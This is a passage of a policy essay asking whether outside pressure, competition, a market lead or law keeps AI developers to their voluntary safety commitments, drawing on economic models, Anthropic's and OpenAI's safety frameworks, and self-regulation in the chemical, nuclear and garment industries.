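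Greif and his co-authors concluded that a guild had to punish members who broke its embargoes. In 1358 the Hansa, a league of German trading towns, embargoed Bruges and threatened any town or merchant that disobeyed with permanent expulsion. To break the embargo, Bruges offered trading privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which was outside the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges gave in two years later. The new agreement spelled out the merchants' privileges in great detail, so that neither side could reinterpret them later.

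von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute the last step. In their version, guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but didn't need to punish members who broke an embargo. If they are right, a boycott needs less discipline than the original model implies, but it still needs an organisation.

### Which assumptions carry over to AI

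The guild model leaves out competing cities, so it fits a dominant developer better than a developer with close rivals. Its merchants have nowhere else to sell, but they can still protect themselves by all staying home. So a boycott can work without a close substitute, as long as customers can bear to go without the product for a while. Greif's chapter also describes a boycott that did rely on a rival. When the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on Jewish traders around 1050, they sent their goods to Tunisia, and he backed down after a year. A dominant developer's customers would have no close substitute to switch to.

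A developer can also bargain with customers one at a time, as Bruges did. If a boycott began to hurt, the developer could offer a large hospital group a discount or early access to the next model. The first few customers to accept would probably get the best terms.

The assumption that one more customer is worth nothing to the developer fits less well. It is nearly true when a developer has sold all its computing power, because another buyer will replace any customer who leaves. But a developer with spare capacity loses money on every cancelled contract, so even an uncoordinated boycott would cost it something.

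The merchants retaliated because the ruler had cheated them or people like them, whereas a broken safety promise mostly endangers people who are not customers. On the other hand, a ruler could rob merchants quietly, one by one, while everyone can see when a company releases a model to the public in breach of its promise. Customers don't need a guild to tell them about the release, although they may need an expert to explain that it broke a promise.

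AI customers also have nothing like the Hansa's power to expel members who broke an embargo. They could organise more easily with the developer's help, and Greif's chapter explains why a powerful party might provide it. Rulers often let foreign merchants organise, because merchants who didn't feel safe stayed away. In 1283 King Edward I complained that poor protection was keeping foreign merchants out of England. A dominant developer would have the same reason to help its customers organise if distrust were reducing its sales. But if customers buy anyway because they have no alternative, the developer gains very little by making its promises believable.

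### Whether competition makes reputation work

Economic models give conflicting answers on whether firms guard their reputations more carefully when they have competitors. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, found that competition can be what makes a firm work hard. In his model, some firms are careless by nature, and the others choose each period whether to take care. Customers see only the results, which are sometimes bad even when a firm takes care.

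Hörner, following an argument by Bengt Holmström, argues that a monopolist cannot stay careful forever in this setting. If it did, customers would eventually become convinced that it was careful and blame any failure on bad luck. Failures would then hardly reduce its revenue, so it would stop taking care.

Suppose customers are 99% sure that a firm is careful. Careful firms succeed 95% of the time and careless ones 80%. After one failure, customers are still 96% sure, and they expect the firm to succeed only about half a percentage point less often. A monopolist would lose very little. But if several rivals with clean records charge the same price, every customer has a reason to switch, even though the difference is tiny. In the equilibrium that Hörner studies, customers leave after a single failure. This makes firms very careful, but it also drives out good firms that were merely unlucky.

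Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. As in Klein and Leffler's model, firms stay honest only if they can charge more than their costs in the future. But a firm's temptation to cheat depends on those future prices rather than today's, so it can cut its price for one period, still credibly promise good quality, and take customers from its rivals. This is profitable if the new customers stay, but when every firm can do it, competition removes the high prices that made honesty worthwhile.

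One of Kranton's formulas also bears on dominance. To stay honest, a firm must earn a margin on each sale, over the cost of good quality, of at least

(1 − d)/d × (highest share ÷ average share) × saving from cheating

where the shares are of the market. If cheating saves $9 per customer and d is 0.9, a firm with a steady share needs a margin of $1. If its share is sometimes three times its average, it needs $3, because in a good year it has many customers to cheat and expects fewer later. By this reasoning, a developer that thinks its lead is about to end may be more tempted to break a promise than one that expects to stay ahead.

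Competition can have both effects, as Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, showed with a model of one firm that can cheat and n rivals that never do. The firm keeps its word if

H/(1 − d) ≥ C + d/(1 − d) × B

where H is its yearly profit with a good reputation, C is its profit in the year it cheats, and B is its yearly profit after everyone has stopped trusting it. More rivals reduce all three, but at different rates. In one of his examples, the firm keeps its word only if it has between 3 and 23 rivals.

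His formulas show why. With no rivals, the firm in that example would lose less than 4% of its profit by losing its reputation, because people would still buy an inferior product that had no substitute. With ten rivals, it would lose about 15%, enough to deter it from cheating. With fifty, it would lose more than half, but its profit would already be so small that cheating once would bring in about 60% more than a year of honest business.

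Much of the disagreement is about what a firm earns after it is caught cheating. Kranton, like Klein and Leffler, assumes it earns nothing, so having no rivals cannot protect it. That assumption is reasonable for a baker in a town with many bakers, but not for a developer with no close substitute, and Bar-Isaac's model is more useful for that case. However, his range of 3 to 23 rivals depends on the numbers he chose, so it can't be used to work out how many AI developers there should be. Customers in all these models also eventually learn how good the product was, whereas an AI developer's customers may never learn whether it ran a test it had promised.

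### When later opinion stops mattering

All these models apply only if the company will still depend on outsiders in the future. Klein and Leffler's mechanism breaks down when there is a known last round. AI developers face no such round, but some may expect their AI systems to become so capable that the developers no longer need anyone's trust. A company might reach that point by using its AI systems to do its own research and run its own businesses, so that it no longer needed most of its staff and customers.

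Even a small chance of getting beyond the reach of outsiders can change a company's behaviour. In the original example, if the company thinks that chance is slightly more than 4% each year, the threat falls from $14.4bn to below $10bn and the breach pays. The decision depends on what managers believe about their prospects. If they are wrong, they will regret the breach later, but the company will already have broken its promise.

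The guild model depends heavily on this assumption. The ruler's tax revenue came from merchants and would keep coming from them as long as he ruled. A developer in the position just described would be more like a ruler who expects to find a gold mine and no longer need the merchants' taxes.

Probably no company could become this independent. Even a developer that needed no customers would need chips and electricity, and perhaps permission to build its next data centre. A large lead in an ordinary market also has the opposite effect on d. A company that expects to sell the best model for twenty years has more reason to worry about what its customers will think of it, as long as they remain free to use the model less.

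### The reply that a dominant developer has more to lose

Defenders of outside pressure can answer that dominance also makes a reputation more valuable. The dominant developer in the example earns a surplus of $50bn. With p at 0.8 and d at 0.9, it keeps its promise if a breach would cost it about $1.4bn a year, or less than 3% of that surplus. The company with close rivals earns a surplus of $20bn and would have to stand to lose about 7% of it to keep the same promise. So dominance weakens the threat only if it makes customers much less willing to leave.

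Customers might not have to leave altogether. A developer can be a year ahead at finding security flaws but barely ahead at drafting contracts, so a bank could keep using that developer's model for security and give the rest of its work to a competitor. The bank would lose little by doing so, and a 3% loss for the developer seems quite possible if enough customers did the same.

A dominant developer is also likely to attract more attention than its competitors, because journalists and campaigners with limited time will probably look first at the company with the most capable models. This attention raises p, but that only helps if L is large enough. If a breach costs the company $0.5bn a year, no amount of attention can turn that into a $10bn threat. Attention also does little good if the breach happens inside the company and nobody there discloses it.

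A dominant company would also find it harder to share the blame for an accident. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that an accident at one developer could damage trust in the whole industry. People who stopped trusting AI in general would buy less of it, and a company that made up most of the industry would lose most of those sales. Unlike a boycott in favour of a rival, this loss doesn't require a substitute, but it does require customers to decide that they would rather do without AI.

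## The case that competition breaks promises and a lead helps keep them

A developer with no close rivals has less to fear from delaying a model, because its customers cannot go elsewhere and it can still be ahead afterwards. In a tight race, a developer that holds a model back loses ground if its rivals don't do the same. This suggests that competition may be the main reason developers drop their safety commitments.

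If this is right, the dominant developer in the earlier example would gain less than $10bn by breaking its promise. Suppose $7bn of the $10bn comes from keeping business that a faster rival would otherwise take, and $3bn from collecting revenue sooner. A secure lead removes the $7bn, leaving a gain of $3bn. The threat from outsiders was worth only $3.6bn once customers had nowhere else to go, but that now outweighs the gain. The split is invented and the margin is small, but dominance could still weaken outside pressure and make promises easier to keep at the same time.

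### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

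The parameter μ sets how much teams differ in skill. When it is high, cutting corners rarely changes who wins, but when it is low, a careless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

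When every team knows how capable the others are, the outcome depends on Δ, the capability gap between the top two teams. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

For example, if the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds 40% of the time, and each success is worth 0.5 to the runner-up, for an expected payoff of 0.2. This matches what it could get by overtaking, so the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake it. Doubling the lead to 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

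The chance of disaster, averaged over all possible leads, is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is at most e. A longer formula covers larger values of μ. The table applies both formulas to a few cases.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Skill matters more (μ = 4, e = 1) | 23% | 45% |
| Less enmity (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger here because they shrink the typical lead, which averages μ/(n + 1). Armstrong and colleagues conclude that persuading groups to merge would usually reduce the danger. But more teams can help when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to compensate.

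They also found, to their surprise, that information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the risk is 67% if everyone's capabilities are public but 50% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Public test results may help outsiders check a developer's promises, but they also let companies see when a rival is close.

The model has one race with one winner, whereas the lead in AI has changed hands repeatedly. It shows how a lead could let a developer be cautious without losing the race, but not whether real companies behave this way. The best-documented real case is Anthropic's.

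### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its progress in building them "outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

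Anthropic foresaw the argument from competition and rejected it in a footnote, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its own policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

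The promise survived several revisions. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026), in its public log of changes, admits to small lapses under the first version, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late. In May 2025 the company dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security measures had to stop. But version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

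Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards became recommendations, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

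Anthropic kept a duty to pause for a case it called "Anthropic in the lead", in which it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to meet that standard, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promised to match its competitors' safety measures, pausing if necessary, if it had strong evidence that every competitor near that level of capability could make a similar argument that the risk is contained.

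Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the wording of the lead clause. Since April the company has also said that it may pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This adds no obligation, because the company can consider a pause and decide against it.

### Karnofsky's reasons for the change

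Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, explained his reasons in a personal post on the day of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. In 2023 he had helped METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He says getting one company to pause alone was never a core goal. METR's original proposal suggested a clause that would let a careful developer continue if reckless ones were racing ahead. He mainly wanted the policies to push companies into building safeguards, and to test measures that governments could later require.

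He thinks the old policy did this well when the target was difficult but achievable. He believes Anthropic made its models more resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons than it would have without the policy, partly because staff across the company knew it had publicly set that goal. So competition did not stop Anthropic from keeping some of its difficult promises.

The next level of safeguards was much harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. People generally understood the policy to require that the company be able to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so tightly that the effect would be similar.

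He felt that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because everyone knew that declaring a model over the threshold could force a very damaging pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In these conditions, he thinks, a company that paused alone would look alarmist, and some rivals would treat the pause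 as an opportunity.

Karnofsky partly supports the idea that a lead helps. He thinks it is not totally implausible that a few developers far ahead of everyone else could slow down somewhat because of such policies. But he does not believe any frontier company will pause alone for long on this basis.

### The view that the promise gave way when it began to bind

Critics have a simpler explanation, that the promise lasted until it was about to become expensive. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns, so even a company founded to pursue safety would come under pressure to maximise profit. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the rewrite a "strategic announcement"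 that Anthropic was "open for business".

Karnofsky and these critics disagree about whether keeping the promise would have made anyone safer. They largely agree on the timing, since he himself said the costly safeguards were perhaps two years away.

He also writes of "implied" commitments and says people easily got the impression that the company had bound itself to pause alone, which understates what Anthropic wrote. The original text said "we commit to pause", and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. Anthropic did reserve the right to revise the policy, but its exception was for a rogue state on the brink of causing a global catastrophe, a far narrower case than ordinary competition.

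Karnofsky makes a stronger case for revising the policy openly and early. He thought waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. Waiting would also have made Anthropic look much more like the company in the earlier example, which rewrites its policy a week before a release. Instead, outsiders knew what Anthropic had withdrawn while they still had time to object.

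Any company that wants looser rules can use competition as an excuse, so Anthropic's explanation is only weak evidence that competition was the cause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", but he might have said this even if the main reason had been revenue. Stronger evidence would be a company keeping a burdensome promise during a long lead and dropping it once the lead disappeared. Since these promises began, no developer has had a lead long enough for anyone to observe this.

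### Promises that bind a leader more tightly

OpenAI made an exception for competition ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, it said it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

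On paper, both companies' clauses should bind a dominant developer more tightly than one with close rivals. OpenAI can't use its exception while no other company has a comparably dangerous model to release carelessly. Anthropic must pause if it is clearly ahead and its safeguards fall short. Once it has close rivals, it must pause only if it has not yet matched their safety measures and there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk.

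However, the developer in the earlier example could probably avoid a clause like Anthropic's. Its model can carry out serious cyberattacks, but Anthropic's clause covers only "highly capable" models, a term the company uses for models that automate AI research. As of July 2026, Anthropic's test is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. A model could be a year ahead at hacking without meeting either condition. Anthropic also said in July that steady progress would not count as an acceleration, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help.

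The developer decides for itself whether it is in the lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its best judgement. The duty begins only when the company has "clear evidence" about its competitors, but ends as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant. The evidence will usually be mixed because rivals keep their newest models private, and the company is then free to continue.

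Even an honest manager could misjudge whether a lead is significant. In December 2024, nobody at OpenAI could have been sure about o1's lead, and Google caught up within months.

The pressure that worried Karnofsky could easily return in this form. Staff would now have a reason to conclude that a competitor was close, just as they once had a reason to conclude that a model was not dangerous. He thinks the benefits and drawbacks of the competitor commitments are both fairly small. He sees the commitments as a signal of the company's intentions and doubts that they could solve the coordination problem.

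### What companies did while they were ahead

Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of restraint by a developer with a lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave up sales by releasing the model to selected organisations but not to the public. It did so mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic's own policy did not require this restriction. Version 3.0 listed four kinds of dangerous capability, two of them involving chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks were not on the list. The restriction therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to be careful, but not that it kept a promise it would have preferred to break.

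Anthropic's lead was also small. Transformer judged Mythos only slightly better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public around the same time. The two companies had similar models but made opposite decisions about release, so the size of the lead probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Anthropic may have been more cautious, or it may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

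OpenAI led Epoch AI's capabilities index for most of the period from September 2024 to June 2026, and its record then is mixed. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its safety framework, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

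xAI, which never led that index in the same period, did something similar. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. So a company at the front and a company further back both read their own rules generously when they had a product to ship. OpenAI's rivals were close enough that it may have felt as much pressure as xAI did.

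In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies endorsed slower development. Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right. Ten days after the essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September but has since released its successor.

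Amodei had asked for the industry to slow down together, so Anthropic did not break a promise by launching its model. But it kept selling its best model while it was ahead that autumn, which does little to support the idea that companies in the lead can wait. Anthropic could fairly reply that a lead of a few weeks is not secure.

GPT-6.1 is a different kind of problem for this view, because OpenAI shelved the model while facing strong competitors. The model's faults may explain the decision better than any promise does, but evidently a company in a close race can sometimes hold back.

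### What a lead does not supply

In the racing model, a team with a large enough lead always chooses complete safety, because a disaster would leave it with nothing and waiting does it no harm once no rival can overtake it. Neither assumption fits a real developer very well. The company in the example loses revenue every month it waits, even with no competitors. And if someone uses its model to attack a water company, the people without water may suffer far more than the developer.

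A lead removes one temptation to break a promise, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to keep it. Even with a secure lead, the dominant developer would gain $3bn from an early release. It keeps its promise only because the expected cost of being punished by outsiders is $3.6bn. If the chance that they detect the breach falls from 0.8 to 0.6, that expected cost falls to $2.7bn and breaking the promise becomes profitable again. If nobody can punish a breach, the promise depends on whether the company's managers want to keep it or fear the disaster itself, and those managers can leave or be replaced.

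## The case that outside pressure works only with law behind it

A developer whose customers have no alternative is still subject to a government that can fine it, restrict it or pass new laws. On this view, companies take critics and trade associations seriously because they expect the state to step in if they don't. Once they stop expecting that, the same private pressure achieves much less.

The state can have this effect without acting. In the earlier example, the dominant developer would gain $10bn by breaking its promise and expect to lose only $3.6bn from outsiders' reactions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its managers also see a 20% chance that a scandal would lead to new rules costing the company $40bn. That adds $8bn to the expected loss, bringing it to $11.6bn, so the company keeps its promise. If a change of government cuts the chance to 5%, the threat of new rules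 adds only $2bn and breaking the promise pays, even though customers and critics would be just as angry as before.

OpenAI's restructuring fits this view, because its critics appealed to two attorneys general who could have sued. Other industries have longer records.

### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

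Like today's AI safety frameworks, Responsible Care let each firm set its own targets and assess its own progress. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not say how much, so a firm could arguably comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for ignoring the codes, but it had never done so.

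King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme worked, using the emissions reports that American factories must file by law. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

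Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside the programme.

King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care helped its members cut emissions faster, but their study doesn't establish that the programme made members worse. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, although that test depended heavily on the few firms that joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

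King and Lenox think that some firms joined to hide poor performance. Few outsiders could tell a poor performer from the other members. An AI company may get the same benefit from publishing a vague safety framework.

An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the chemical industry had since modernised the programme's codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. In the same article, Lenox attributed the industry's long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. So outside pressure probably did reduce pollution, even though the voluntary programme didn't. But the public knew how much each plant emitted only because the law made companies report it.

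King also allowed for enforcement by private groups, so his position is weaker than the claim that only law works. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through either campaign groups or the threat of regulation, usually with impartial checks as well.

### Promises made under inspection

A regulator can also influence whether companies keep promises that go beyond its rules. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police their own compliance, and these were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors.

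Short and Toffel found that facilities were less likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Regular inspection, by contrast, seems to have helped. Facilities with poor compliance records, which outsiders most want to change, were also less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

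The facilities chose whether to make a commitment, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of inspection from differences between the facilities. If the pattern carries over to AI, a government that wants companies to keep their safety promises should probably spend less effort pressing them to sign new ones and more effort checking what they do.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

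After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to it. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, judge each plant against standards that often go beyond the law. INPO gives the plant's owner a report and a numerical rating, which it keeps from the public.

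According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is unclear from them how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

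The best-known study of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the utilities. Rees judged INPO highly successful, but according to King and Lenox he also called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

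INPO has private sanctions as well. If a utility ignores its findings, INPO's chief executive can raise the matter with the utility's chief executive, then with its board, and finally INPO can suspend the utility's membership. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would make it harder for the utility to get insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's evaluation reports. Since federal rules require nuclear operators to carry insurance, this private threat also rests partly on law.

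Some people in the industry give the regulator less credit. Claims Journal (2010) attributed INPO's success to private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, not to federal authority or penalties. The executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, and embarrassment in front of their peers may well be a strong motive. But they had always worked under a regulator that could close their plants, so their experience doesn't show how they would have behaved without one.

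Nuclear start-ups may soon provide better evidence. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several start-ups designing new reactors have held back from INPO. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. That company, at least, wants to know what the law will be before it makes a voluntary promise. Some of this reluctance may not last, since another company, Oklo, hoped to join within the year, and many developers of new reactors are still years from producing electricity.

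The NRC also plans fewer inspections, and its chair has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right that the industry's self-regulation depends on the threat of NRC enforcement, inspections are part of the reason for that culture, and cutting them could weaken it.

INPO's record offers some encouragement about a dominant AI developer, because utilities improved even though, for much of INPO's history, most were regional monopolies whose customers could not leave. But INPO's inspectors understood the plants because they ran similar ones, and each utility depended on the others to operate safely. A developer far ahead of its competitors would have few peers who could judge its work, and it would have less to fear from their mistakes.

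### A promise that unions could enforce

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing brands had relied for years on voluntary codes of conduct and private audits to keep their suppliers' workers safe. The following month, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories.

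Engineers inspected the factories and published the results. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford repairs, and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its commitments, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the decision. Two global unions brought cases against two brands in 2016. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3m. By the time the first Accord ended in 2018, factories had fixed more than four in five of the hazards originally found by inspectors.

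Private parties wrote and enforced the Accord's rules without a regulator, but they could do so because courts uphold contracts. Garment workers in Dhaka had no purchases to withhold from a European retailer, but the Accord let their unions bring a claim against it. An AI developer could sign a similar contract with, say, an association of water companies, promising not to release a model that can attack them until outside testers have approved its safeguards.

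A rival scheme makes the case for legal force less clear. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to bring claims. It also inspected factories and reported similar progress on repairs. After such a visible disaster, public anger may have been enough to keep companies to their commitments for a few years. A dominant developer would probably not sign a contract like the Accord unless it faced similar anger or a government demanded it.

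### When opt-in promises do better than rules for everyone

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this kind of enforceable promise. In the model, two teams race to develop a very profitable AI system. A careful team pays for safety precautions and moves at speed 1. A team that rushes skips them and moves at speed s, but has a probability r of a disaster in which it loses everything.

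If both teams are careful, they finish together and each gets half the prize. If both rush, they still split the prize, but they reach it s times as fast and only with probability 1 − r. When the prize is much larger than any income along the way, rushing is better for the two teams together if s × (1 − r) is greater than 1.

The table shows a team's expected payoff when s is 1.5, as a share of the prize, adjusted for how quickly the team wins it.

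| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both rush | One rushes against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

In the model, both teams do better by rushing when the chance of disaster is 20%, but rushing is not worth the risk when it is 90%. At 50%, each team would gain by rushing past a careful rival, but both lose if both rush. This conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

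A regulator that punishes every team for rushing can prevent the bad outcome when the risk is in the middle range, but it also stops teams from rushing when the risk is low and rushing would benefit them both. Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to promise to be careful. A team that promises and then rushes is punished by being slowed down. A team that refuses to promise faces no penalty, but rivals that would have been careful under an agreement rush too.

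With this option, teams rushed less in the middle range but could still rush when the risk was low. It made little difference whether the other team or an outside institution punished the cheat. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams made promises and broke them.

The conclusion that this is better than regulating everyone depends on counting only the two teams. In the model, a team that causes a disaster loses its prize and nobody else is harmed, so a 30% chance of disaster can be worth taking. If a disaster also did damage to outsiders equal to the whole prize, rushing would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were below about 17%. If the damage were ten times the prize, the limit would be about 3%. When disasters can badly hurt outsiders, a general rule would suppress a much smaller amount of harmless risk-taking.

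The promises in the model are also firmer than most real ones. Teams always find out who cheated, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to make companies comply. A dominant developer would have less reason to make such an agreement, because it can win the race without promises from others.

### How an AI promise can become legally binding

A company that breaks a promise can face legal trouble if it misled its customers or investors, or if a state requires it to follow the framework.

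To win a deception case under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, the FTC must show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine, but breaking the order can be expensive. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn for violating the order.

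A developer that rewrites its policy a week before a release is harder to hold liable, because its current policy accurately describes what it does. The FTC might argue that customers with annual contracts had paid for the old policy. It made a related argument in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. But the FTC would still have to show that safeguards against, say, cyberattacks on strangers had mattered to the customers. The FTC has investigated AI companies, but it does not seem to have brought a public case over a broken safety framework.

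Shareholders can sue if a company's false statements inflated its share price, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case. In 2022 Boeing paid $200m to settle the commission's claims that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. It can be liable for an important misstatement in its registration documents even if it did not mean to mislead anyone. A statement about safety practices in Anthropic's prospectus therefore carries more legal risk than the same statement in a blog post.

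Investors can recover only what they lost, though. If the developer in the example releases its model early and profits rise, its shareholders have nothing to sue over until something goes wrong.

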